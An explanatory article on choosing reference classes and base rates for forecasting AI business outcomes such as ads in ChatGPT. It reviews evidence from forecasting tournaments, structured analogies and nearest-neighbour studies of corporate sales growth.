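# How to Pick Reference Classes When Forecasting the Commercialization of AI Products

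## What is a reference class, and what is there to forecast about AI products?

Reference class forecasting predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of similar past cases, which make up the reference class. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, set out the basic procedure, though most later writers cite the 1979 version. Planners have since used the method to forecast the cost of railways and tunnels, and investors have used it to forecast company growth. AI products are harder to forecast this way because most are only a few years old, so forecasters have to choose past cases from other industries.

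On 1 January 2026, a forecaster could have asked whether ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, would show advertisements to any of its users by 30 June. One possible reference class is free internet services with hundreds of millions of users, such as Google's search engine and Facebook. Most of the famous ones ended up selling advertising, so this class makes ads in ChatGPT look likely, with only the date in doubt. Subscription software is an equally natural class, since OpenAI also sells subscriptions, but advertising is rare in it. A third class is AI products from companies that already had an advertising business. PPC Land (2026) reported that Microsoft and Google were earning billions from ads in such products by January 2026. Assistants from independent AI laboratories resemble ChatGPT most closely, but there were only a handful of them, all too new to provide much evidence.

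The answer was yes. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first test to 9 February, for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. This one outcome does not prove that free internet services were the right reference class, because a forecaster who used subscription software instead and gave a 30 per cent chance may have been either wrong or unlucky.

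### Inside view, outside view, base rate

A forecast takes the outside view if it starts from the outcomes of similar past cases, and the inside view if it is built from the details of the case at hand. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes how executives who take the inside view study the plan and the obstacles to it, imagine how things will unfold, and extend current trends. The research group Epoch AI takes the inside view when it extrapolates OpenAI's revenue at 3.4 times a year. For the advertising question, the inside view in January 2026 included reasons for and against ads. Search Engine Land compared OpenAI's infrastructure commitments of more than $1.4 trillion with its reported run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $20 billion, a gap that gave the company a strong reason to look for new income. It also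 recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that ads could erode trust.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class. If 12 of 20 comparable services had adopted advertising within four years of launch, the base rate would be 60 per cent. Investors use the term more loosely. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) applies it to the whole spread of results in a class, such as the growth rates of companies of a certain size.

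Kahneman and Tversky argue against relying on the details of the case at hand because a plan can fail in many ways. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. Ten independent steps that each have a 95 per cent chance of going to plan will all go to plan only about 60 per cent of the time. People who think through a plan step by step tend to miss this, but the completion dates of past buildings already reflect delays from strikes and storms.

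The same arithmetic can also make a forecast too low. A company might turn to advertising because it runs short of cash, because a rival does so first, or because a small trial in one country goes well. Someone who finds each of these routes improbable may underestimate the chance that the company turns to advertising at all. So for a business-model shift (a change in how a product earns money), the inside view may well lead to an underestimate rather than an overestimate.

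### The reference class problem

The four classes for ChatGPT illustrate a problem much older than software. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) traces it to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, and credits the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, writing in 1949, with the term "reference class". Venn pointed out that any individual has countless attributes and therefore belongs to countless classes. In his example, an insurer wants to know the chance that a man named John Smith will survive another year. Suppose that 98 in 100 men of his age live another year, that 90 in 100 residents of India do, and that 20 in 100 men with cancer do. If Smith belongs to all three groups, each figure is true of its group, but they cannot all be his chance of survival.

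Venn thought the problem was mild when one class sits inside another, as Englishmen do within mankind. The forecaster should then prefer the narrower class, which resembles the individual more closely, and stop narrowing when there are too few cases for a stable average. The problem is worse when the classes only overlap. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). These statistics are compatible, but they don't determine whether a consumptive Englishman should live there. Common sense suggests that his tuberculosis matters more than his nationality, but Venn noted that this judgement relies on knowledge from outside the figures. The only real remedy is to collect statistics on consumptive Englishmen.

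The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many classes, which can give different base rates. ChatGPT, for example, was both a free mass-market service and a subscription product. Forecasters of AI products can seldom solve the problem by collecting figures on products in both classes, because there are so few of them. Treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't remove the problem either. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main accounts of probability also face versions of it.

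### Correcting an inside estimate

After choosing a class, the forecaster still has two numbers to combine, the class average and an estimate based on the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure does this in five steps, which they illustrate with a publisher predicting a book's sales.

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or can at least be estimated. For the book this could be the same author's earlier titles, books on the same topic, or all hardback novels. The author's titles may be too few to cover what could happen and the novels too varied to compare, so books on the topic may be the best choice.
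2. Estimate the distribution of outcomes in the class, meaning the average and the spread around it. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and says 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such intuitions predict outcomes, as a correlation *r* between forecasts and results. A record of past forecasts is the best source. Without one, the publisher can say how often he would pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If he says 80 per cent of the time, then *r* is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
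5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average in proportion: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

In general form:

forecast = class mean + *r* × (inside estimate − class mean)

If the publisher's impressions had no relation to sales, *r* would be 0 and the best guess for every book would be the average. If they predicted sales perfectly, *r* would be 1 and the intuitive estimate would need no correction. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) uses an equation of the same form to separate a company's or an athlete's skill from luck, and advises relying on the class average where luck plays a large part.

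The formula is linear regression, simplified by assuming that people's raw estimates have the same average and spread as the outcomes. This is roughly true when someone matches a top-5-per-cent impression with a top-5-per-cent sales figure. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the publisher what share of manuscripts impressed him more than this one, and what share of books sold more than 12,000 copies. If the two shares agree, he has not yet allowed for uncertainty and his estimate needs correcting. The assumption fails for numbers that are inflated on purpose. Flyvbjerg and colleagues distinguish honest over-optimism from figures that promoters raise to win approval or funding, and a company raising money has a similar motive. The formula would shrink such a figure towards the mean but leave some of the inflation in.

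OpenAI's revenue projection shows how the formula adjusts an extreme estimate. In autumn 2025 the company projected revenue of $145 billion for 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. According to Mauboussin and Callahan, that is a compound annual growth rate (the constant yearly rate that would turn the first figure into the second) of 108 per cent. US public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion grew by an average of 7.0 per cent a year over five years. Nobody has a long record of AI companies' projections from which to calculate *r*, so the value of 0.3 used here is illustrative. The forecast is 7.0 + 0.3 × (108 − 7.0), or about 37 per cent a year, which would bring OpenAI's revenue to roughly $18 billion in 2029.

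OpenAI's reported run rate had already passed that by January 2026. The forecast may have been too low because of the guess about *r*, since 0.6 would have given growth of about 68 per cent a year and $49 billion. It may also have been too low because the class consists mostly of mature companies. Kahneman and Tversky concede that their procedure will hardly ever predict an outcome more extreme than any observed before, but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few such cases only by wrongly predicting many others. That is a good reply for someone who forecasts hundreds of companies, but less reassuring to someone who asks about OpenAI precisely because it has already done something unusual.

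Details of the case also narrow the range of possible outcomes less than one might expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for its class, or 92 per cent as wide when *r* is 0.4. Kahneman and Tversky offered all this as a suggestion for better practice and said that nobody had systematically tested it.

### What there is to forecast

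AI companies earned money in four main ways in late 2026, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists all four in its own business. Consumers paid a flat monthly subscription, such as the $8 that OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced for ChatGPT Go in the United States. Developers who built AI models into their own software paid by use, through an interface called an API. Businesses and other organisations signed enterprise contracts for their staff. Advertisers paid to reach people on the free and cheapest plans. The mix differed by company. For example, Neowin reported that Anthropic had said it would not put ads in its assistant, Claude.

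Questions about this business come in three kinds, and each needs its own data.

Some forecasts are about whether and when a company will adopt a business model, such as ads in ChatGPT. The forecaster needs a list of products that could have made the same change, with the date each one launched and the date, if any, when it changed. Products that have not changed must stay on the list. Claude, which has no ads, is a censored case, meaning that the event had not happened when observation ended. Leaving such cases out makes adoption look more common and faster than it is. The forecaster also needs to define the event the same way for every product. OpenAI began testing ads in America in February 2026 and announced their launch in Britain, Japan and three other countries on 11 August, so mixing first tests with wider launches could shift the date for this case alone by half a year.

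Other questions are about how large the revenue will become. The outcome is an amount, so counting yeses and noes doesn't help. The forecaster needs revenue at the start and after a fixed number of years, on the same measure for every case. Run rates and annual revenue aren't comparable. ChatGPT's ads reached a run rate of $1 billion in under 200 days, which does not mean that they had brought in $1 billion. Large databases exist for whole companies, such as Theising's, which covers 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. But advertising in ChatGPT is one line of business within a firm, and records of those are much scarcer. Mauboussin and Callahan have the same mismatch when they compare Oracle's cloud division with entire companies.

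Another kind of question is whether a business model will last, such as whether ChatGPT will still carry ads in 2030 or whether flat subscriptions will survive. The class for these questions contains only products that had already adopted the model, followed until they dropped it or closed. Failures are the cases most likely to be missing, because dead products leave few traces and nobody updates their web pages, and this causes survivorship bias. Mauboussin and colleagues guard against it by keeping dead companies in their data, most of which go back to 1950. But a business model can end without the company failing, since a firm can abandon advertising and prosper.

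### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters score probabilities with the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared gap between the probabilities given and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Someone who forecast a 70 per cent chance of ads in ChatGPT by June 2026 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on that question, and would have scored 0.49 if the ads had not come. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

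Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. If three of ten products adopt advertising within a year, a forecaster who gave each a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but did not distinguish between the products. A second forecaster who gave 80 per cent to the three that adopted it and 10 per cent to the rest is slightly underconfident but scores 0.019, which is far better.

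For amounts such as revenue, the equivalent test is how often the result lands inside the forecaster's stated range. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure of, the true value typically fell outside them more than 25 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, with ranges about as reliable as they claimed. They face much the same problem every day and learn the answer the day after, while people who forecast AI revenue get only a handful of results a year.

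## Do forecasters who use reference classes do better?

Much of the evidence for using reference classes comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the tournaments, with 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Tournaments provide quick feedback, which people who predict AI revenue lack. The project also ran experiments to find out what makes people forecast better. Its training, which included the use of reference classes, clearly improved forecasts, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from reference classes.

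### Training forecasters

The project randomly assigned volunteers to a training course or to no training. The course took no more than an hour and by the third year was called CHAMPS KNOW, after the initials of its ten guidelines. The C stands for comparison classes, the project's term for reference classes. Forecasters are meant to find suitable ones and calculate base rates. The other CHAMPS guidelines cover hunting for information, updating forecasts, using statistical models, reviewing past forecasts and choosing where to spend effort. KNOW is a checklist for political questions and covers powerful people, institutional rules, other perspectives and unlikely shocks.

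Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four yearly tournaments, by 10, 12, 6 and 7 per cent in turn. A 10 per cent improvement takes a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is roughly the effect of giving 58 rather than 55 per cent to every event that goes on to happen. That gain is small but worthwhile for an hour of training. The yearly comparisons cover between about 200 and 400 people, because the project counted only those who answered more than 30 questions. This weakens the random assignment somewhat, since training may have affected who kept going.

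In the first year the project also tried a course on scenario thinking. It taught people to make their probabilities add up, question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. Its five steps did not include reference classes, yet the people who took it improved by 11 per cent, about as much as those who learned to use base rates. Perhaps any hour of instruction in careful thinking would have helped. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often that year, which explained part of their advantage.

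In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick the guidelines they had used each time they explained a forecast, then compared the ticks from 6,714 explanations with the scores. Using reference classes was the only one of the ten guidelines significantly linked to better forecasts when the researchers analysed them all together. Two guidelines, reviewing past forecasts and considering other perspectives, were linked to worse forecasts. People usually review a forecast after it has gone wrong, so the bad forecasts probably led to the reviews. The link between reference classes and good forecasts could also arise because careful people both look up past cases and forecast well. The researchers warned that the guidelines build on one another and that their experiment could not separate the contribution of each.

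### Reading forecasters' reasons

Ticking a box is weak evidence of how a forecaster reasoned. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues instead looked for reference classes in forecasters' written rationales. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives at least a rough idea of how often such launches happen.

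The researchers trained software on 200 explanations, half of which used a reference class. It learned to look for words such as "year", "average" and "last", and scored each of the remaining explanations from 0 to 1. To check the software, one of the researchers rated more than 300 other explanations without seeing its scores. The correlation between the researcher's ratings and the software's scores was 0.52, so the software is useful but makes many mistakes.

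They applied the software to two sets of forecasts. The first came from a 2019 tournament in which 485 people, hired through the online piecework site Mechanical Turk, wrote 27,507 explanations. The correlation between a person's use of reference classes and their accuracy was 0.18. The second came from the four years of the Good Judgment Project and had 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters. There the correlation was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the text that the researchers measured. Squaring these correlations shows that use of reference classes was associated with about 3 per cent of the variance in accuracy in 2019 and 10 per cent in the earlier data. In the project's fourth year, the software's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for forecasters' own tick-box reports.

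These results don't prove that using reference classes caused the better forecasts. Accurate forecasters wrote more, and a longer explanation is more likely to mention past cases. In the 2019 data, the correlation between length and the software's score was above 0.7. Use of reference classes predicted accuracy better than length alone, but intelligence, spare time or interest in the subject could make someone more likely both to look up past cases and to forecast well. The software may also pick out people who look up figures of any kind, since the words it relies on are common in discussions of trends.

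The random assignment of training helps a little here. Training raised the software's score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, after the researchers adjusted for trained forecasters' longer explanations. Karvetski and colleagues call the increase strong, but it looks too small to account for the whole gain in accuracy. The use of reference classes also differed less between the project's "superforecasters" (its top performers from earlier years) and ordinary teams with the same training than between trained and untrained forecasters. The superforecasters stood out more for weighing opposing considerations.

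### Structured analogies

A more direct test is to ask some experts to work from past cases and others to use their usual judgement. Green and Armstrong (2007) did this in *Structured analogies for forecasting* with eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts would not recognise them. Their 2004 working paper of the same title describes the method in five steps.

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, if possible with a list of outcomes it could have.
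2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar past situations as possible, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each past situation from 0 to 10 for similarity, and says which of the possible outcomes it corresponds to.
5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a rule fixed in advance. In the test, the forecast was the outcome of the situation that the expert had rated most similar.

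The experts do not make the forecast themselves. Green and Armstrong suspected that people who can use analogies however they like stop looking once they find one that supports what they already think.

The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were right. Chance is the accuracy of picking at random from the list of outcomes.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
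| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes demanding 55 per cent of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee whose job was downgraded | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer deciding on new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Supermarket chain considering a new sales arrangement | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Neighbouring states in a dispute over water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
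| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| **Average** | **28** | **32** | **46** |

Unaided experts were barely better than chance, and the method beat them in seven of the eight conflicts. With the method, forecasts were right 38 per cent of the time when the expert could think of one analogy and 56 per cent when the expert could think of two or more. When experts had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, they were right 60 per cent of the time, though that last figure comes from only 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict. People with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than people with less.

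The rule also did better than the experts' own use of their analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of the analogies they had listed. Those forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent. This supports Kahneman and Tversky's advice to correct an intuitive estimate with a formula.

Green and Armstrong also pooled all 210 analogies and tried four ways of combining them, such as choosing the outcome that most of them pointed to. These methods were right only 39 or 40 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for following each expert's closest analogy. So knowing several cases was a sign of a useful expert, but combining all the cases into one large reference class and counting them equally did not improve the forecast.

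The study has serious limits. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green and Armstrong did not randomly assign all the experts. They argued that random assignment was unnecessary because they wanted expertise, not a representative sample. But the method takes more effort than giving an opinion, and fewer people replied when asked to use it, so those who did may have been keener or better informed. The researchers also moved 44 forecasts from experts who could think of no analogy into the unaided group. They say this favoured unaided judgement because those forecasts were slightly more accurate than the others in the group.

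The results are less impressive for business questions. In the three conflicts about a company's strategic decision (the takeover, the new plants and the supermarket's sales arrangement), the method improved accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 in the other five. The takeover forecasts remained worse than chance. Green and Armstrong found an earlier marketing study in which a similar technique forecast the sales effect of promotions no better than an expert buyer. They also found a more encouraging experiment, in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Participants who thought about similar past situations were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish within their own estimate. But people predicting their own work have an obvious reason for optimism, which an outsider forecasting an AI company may not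 share.

### Investments and films

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested reference classes on two business problems, private-equity investments and film revenues. They report that a reference class of investments performed better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a group at a private-equity firm that forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path from start to finish, including the steps and milestones needed to meet its targets. The median forecast was about 50 per cent. The group then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones, and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. This suggests that the first forecast was too optimistic, but the investment was still running, so its actual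 return was unknown.

The film test had known outcomes. Lovallo and colleagues used similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with judgements of how closely each past case resembles the new one. A plain reference class gives every case equal weight, so a forecaster has to decide whether to include a doubtful one. With similarity ratings, the forecaster can include it but give it less weight.

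A weighted average is the simplest way to do this. Suppose that three past films earned $40 million, $100 million and $160 million, and that viewers rate their similarity to a new film as 8, 4 and 1. The plain average is $100 million. The weighted average is

(8 × 40 + 4 × 100 + 1 × 160) / (8 + 4 + 1) ≈ $68 million,

because the most similar film earned the least. These numbers are only an illustration. In the actual study people saw just a poster and a sentence or two about each film, and rated its similarity to a reference class of 40 others, which the researchers had chosen by genre, actors and story line. The researchers then added the ratings to a regression, a statistical formula that predicts revenue from features such as the budget and whether it is an action film.

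The new method forecast better than regressions without the similarity ratings. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo put its average error at 25 per cent. The head of a film studio had told him that the studio's average error was 100 per cent, so Lovallo concluded that he could cut it by three quarters. The comparison is shaky because the studio head gave that figure in a meeting, and it wasn't measured on the same films. It also doesn't match the studio head's own examples, which were films forecast to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, a miss of 50 per cent. The fair comparison is with the ordinary regression, and the 25 per cent figure alone isn't enough to work out how much the ratings improved on it. McKinsey Quarterly's claim that the right reference class can reduce estimation errors by 70 per cent needs similar caution.

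Still, the studio was using very little of the available information. Its head told Lovallo that he sometimes based a forecast on one comparable film and had never used more than two. Research on company profits also favours using many cases. *Forecasting Earnings Using k Nearest Neighbors* describes a model that predicts a company's earnings from those of companies with a similar recent history. The model was most accurate on its tuning data, from 1979 to 1995, when it used 90 similar companies and two years of each company's history. This differs from Green and Armstrong's result with pooled analogies, perhaps because a database can supply 90 close matches while an expert's third or fourth analogy may already be a poor one. Forecasters of AI products are in a position more like the expert's, since they have no database with dozens of close matches.

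Lovallo also advises a team to agree on its reference class before anyone sees the result, so that nobody can adjust the class to get a better answer. One of his own examples shows why this matters, because he chose its class after the outcome was known. In the 1970s the music company EMI began selling the CT scanner, a new kind of X-ray machine that one of its researchers had developed. EMI had little experience selling medical equipment, and competitors with better distribution overtook it. Lovallo suggests that a class of newcomers selling new medical devices would have shown a low chance of success. That may well be true, but someone making the forecast in 1972 could have chosen a class of successful inventions instead.

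### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments, and researchers can inspect how they work more easily than they can inspect people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared bots with its professional forecasters in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals won all four, though one margin was small enough to be due to luck. By 2026 the gap had narrowed considerably. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that humans came first and second in the spring Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. It concludes that the best humans and the best bots were too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly better at finance and humans slightly better at everything else. Luck matters a lot in a single cup, and Preseen's bot was only fortieth partway through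 the summer one.

There is some evidence that the better bots rely more on base rates. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament. Among prize winners, 40 per cent of the top 15 said their bots explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7 per cent of the bottom half. About a third of the winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already been resolved, and none of the non-winners did. These are again correlations, from a small group's reports about their own bots. The survey covered many practices, so a few would probably appear to help by chance. In earlier tournaments, the choice of underlying AI model mattered more than any technique.

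Bots do not always explain their forecasts in terms of past cases. Astral Codex Ten asked a bot from FutureSearch for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It answered 7 per cent, and most of its explanation listed things that would all have to go right, from the biology of the viruses to public willingness to use a nasal spray. That is mainly the inside view, although the bot also mentioned fifty years of failed attempts at a vaccine. Preseen's bot gave 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10. Their agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know for many years whether they were right.

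### From a few months to several years

Most of this evidence is about events a few months away. Questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for an average of 97 days, and 70 per cent were about politics and international relations, with only 4 per cent about technology. The evidence is therefore much more relevant to forecasting whether ChatGPT would carry ads by 30 June 2026 than whether it will still carry them in 2030.

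Evidence on longer-range forecasts is scarce. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. For events one to five years ahead, experts had trouble beating forecasts that simply extended past rates of change in leaders, policies and economic indicators. This is good evidence for using base rates over a period that matters for business forecasts.

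Tetlock also asked a few people for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. He, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* once the 25 years were up. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, almost all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list, and also estimated the chance that various borders would change or regions secede. The researchers compared the forecasts with a simple rule that gave every country the base rate for the period. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequency of later events, which nobody could have known at the time.

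Even so, specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the base rate. Their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists. They were good at telling likely proliferators from unlikely ones, which a single base rate cannot do. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but specialists (0.097) did no better than non-specialists (0.092). Average scores worsened by about 0.002 for each extra year ahead on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, so a border forecast for 25 years ahead was about 0.1 worse than one for five.

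These results suggest that a base rate is a good starting point for a long-range forecast, but knowledge of the case can improve it, at least where experts understand what drives the outcome. However, the study was small, and only four of the 13 people in 1988 were specialists. Everyone also answered quickly, and 65 per cent of all the probabilities were zero, partly because the scale had no step between 0 and 10 per cent.

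The choice of countries also had a large effect on the base rate. The researchers included only places that could plausibly acquire nuclear weapons or had once tried to. Over 25 years, 5 of their 42 forecasting questions ended in a change, or 12 per cent. Three countries made those changes, since two of them were on both lists. Counting all of the world's roughly 200 states, including Iceland and Fiji, would have lowered the rate to about 1.5 per cent. Including hobby projects that could never have attracted an advertiser would similarly lower the base rate for a list of free internet services.

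Long-range questions also require people to combine risks over time, which many do badly. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A product with a 10 per cent chance each year of dropping its flat subscription has a 41 per cent chance of doing so within five years. Adding the yearly chances gives 50 per cent, which is too high. Some people instead guess too low, staying near the original 10 per cent.

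This formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is more realistic for national borders than for AI companies. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, with less than a quarter of cases changing in 25 years, whereas ChatGPT's advertising grew from a test into a large business within months. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI specialists have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have, though it gives no figures. If that is right, a forecaster who knows the AI industry well should give more weight to the inside view than the tournament results alone suggest, especially on questions that depend on how capable the models become.

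## Which features should decide what belongs in the class?

A forecaster who follows Venn's advice to narrow the class until the cases run short still has to decide which features to narrow by and how few cases are too few.

A formula helps with the trade-off between a wide class of unlike cases and a narrow class of similar ones. Suppose that a forecaster uses the average growth of a class to estimate the growth to expect from one company. If the cases are independent, the expected squared error is

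mismatch² + σ²/*n*

The expected squared error from using the class average to estimate a company's expected growth is mismatch² + σ²/*n*. The mismatch is the gap between the true average of the class and the company's expected growth, σ is the standard deviation of growth within the class, and *n* is the number of cases. If σ is 15 percentage points, a wide class of 400 companies with a mismatch of 4 points has an expected squared error of 16 + 0.6 = 16.6. A narrow class of 10 companies with a mismatch of 1 point has a larger error, 1 + 22.5 = 23.5. With the same mismatch, the narrow class does better once it has 15 cases.

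Forecasters can count the cases and measure the spread, but they can't observe the mismatch, because that would require already knowing the company's expected growth. They can learn which features tend to keep it small only by testing them on past companies.

### Finding a company's nearest neighbours

In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) used a rule to pick the similar cases for forecasting a company's sales growth. They objected that people in earlier studies, including those by Green and Armstrong and by Lovallo, picked similar cases by judgement, which favours cases that come easily to mind.

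1. Choose one feature, such as operating margin (operating profit as a percentage of sales), and decide how many years ahead to forecast.
2. List the candidates from a fixed number of past years. Each candidate is one company in one year, and the forecaster must already know how much it grew afterwards. For a forecast of growth from 2018 to 2019, a 30-year window runs from 1988 to 2017.
3. Rank the candidates by the feature and find where the target company would fall in the ranking.
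4. Take the closest candidates, half from just above the target and half from just below. The researchers tried classes of 1, 2.5 and 5 per cent of all candidates, and required at least 20 members. A target near the top or bottom of the ranking gets the top or bottom slice.
5. Read the forecast off the neighbours' outcomes. Their median growth is a single best guess, and the range from their 5th to their 95th percentile is a 90 per cent interval.

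Extreme values, which are common in company accounts, distort ranks less than raw values. The median operating margin in the researchers' data was 6 per cent, but the mean was minus 403 per cent, because some companies had large losses and almost no sales. The method also builds a new class around each target, whereas fixed groups, such as Mauboussin and Callahan's size classes, can separate a company near a boundary from its closest neighbours. Like any reference class, the neighbours are a good guide only if the link between the feature and later growth stays the same over time.

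### Testing the classes

A class gives a whole distribution of possible growth rates, while the company has only one actual growth rate. To compare them, Theising and colleagues calculated where the result fell within the class:

*p* = (number of class members that grew no faster than the company) / (size of the class)

A company that grew faster than 14 of its 20 neighbours has a *p* of 0.7. Statisticians call this calculation the probability integral transform. If the classes describe the possible outcomes correctly, the values of *p* for many companies will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one company in ten will fall in the bottom tenth of its class. If far more than a tenth fall in the top tenth, the classes predict too little growth. If too many fall at both ends, the classes cover too narrow a range of outcomes.

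The researchers checked the spread at nine points, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, and added up the gaps between each point's expected and actual positions. They ranked the features by this total instead of running significance tests, because with 100,000 to 300,000 forecasts even a trivial gap would be statistically significant.

### The results

The data covered 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019, excluding finance and property firms. Each forecast used only information from before its date. For each horizon, the researchers tried 27 features with different class sizes and windows.

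Grouping companies by past changes in operating margin produced the best classes at every horizon. For growth one year ahead, the best feature was the change in margin over the previous six years, with an average gap of 0.17 percentage points. An interval meant to contain 95 per cent of outcomes would have contained very nearly that share. Industry codes, which analysts commonly use to find comparable companies, did worst at horizons of one, three and five years.

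The table gives the average gap in percentage points for the best version of each method. The figures for all firms and for combined features come from the 2024 follow-up by Theising alone.

| Class | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several features combined | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Similar past change in operating margin | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| All firms | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.59 | 3.16 |
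| Similar size (Mauboussin and Callahan) | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Same broad industry | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Same narrow industry | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 3.18 |

A class of all firms gave better forecasts than either industry class at one, three and five years. Choosing by industry discarded cases without making the remaining firms' growth more alike. Theising notes that this fits earlier research, which found that growth rates are distributed similarly across very different kinds of firm. Another possible reason is that an industry's booms and slumps seldom repeat, so its recent past is misleading.

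Theising and colleagues suggest that margins worked well because they reflect a lot of information, such as how strong a company is against its competitors. But margin changes were more useful for predicting how uncertain growth was than how fast it would be. Growth varied much more among companies whose margins had changed a lot in either direction. For forecasts from 2018, with companies ranked by margin change, the reference class for those in the middle had median growth of 3.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 12 points. For companies a tenth of the way from the top, the median was 4.7 per cent and the standard deviation 29 points. For those a tenth of the way from the bottom, the median was about zero and the standard deviation 27 points.

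In the follow-up, Theising combined several features by first using principal component analysis, which condenses many overlapping measurements into a few summary numbers, and then looking for companies close to the target on each summary. This cut the total gap by 38 to 71 per cent compared with the best single feature, with the largest gain at one year. The best classes used only two or three summaries and included companies close to the target on any one of them. Requiring companies to be close on all of them generally did worse. Adding many features without condensing them first also did worse than using a single feature, with gaps 1.7 to 3.7 times as large. The follow-up therefore gives little support to the idea that a good class must match the target in as many ways as possible.

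Part of the improvement may come from trying more options. Theising tested 67,420 combinations of features and settings for each horizon and reported the best, while the earlier paper had tested a few hundred. No fresh data remained to check the best combinations. The outcomes also leave out companies that disappeared. Only 48 per cent of cases were still in the data ten years later, so a ten-year forecast from these classes describes the growth of survivors.

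### Amazon in 2019

Theising and colleagues used the method to check analysts' forecasts of Amazon's growth from 2018 to 2019. Amazon's operating margin had risen by 4.16 percentage points in six years. Companies with the most similar margin changes had median growth of 3.7 per cent the following year. The 43 analysts expected growth of between 13.9 and 22.8 per cent, which would put Amazon above 77 to 88 per cent of its class. The researchers said analysts should have good reasons for such optimism.

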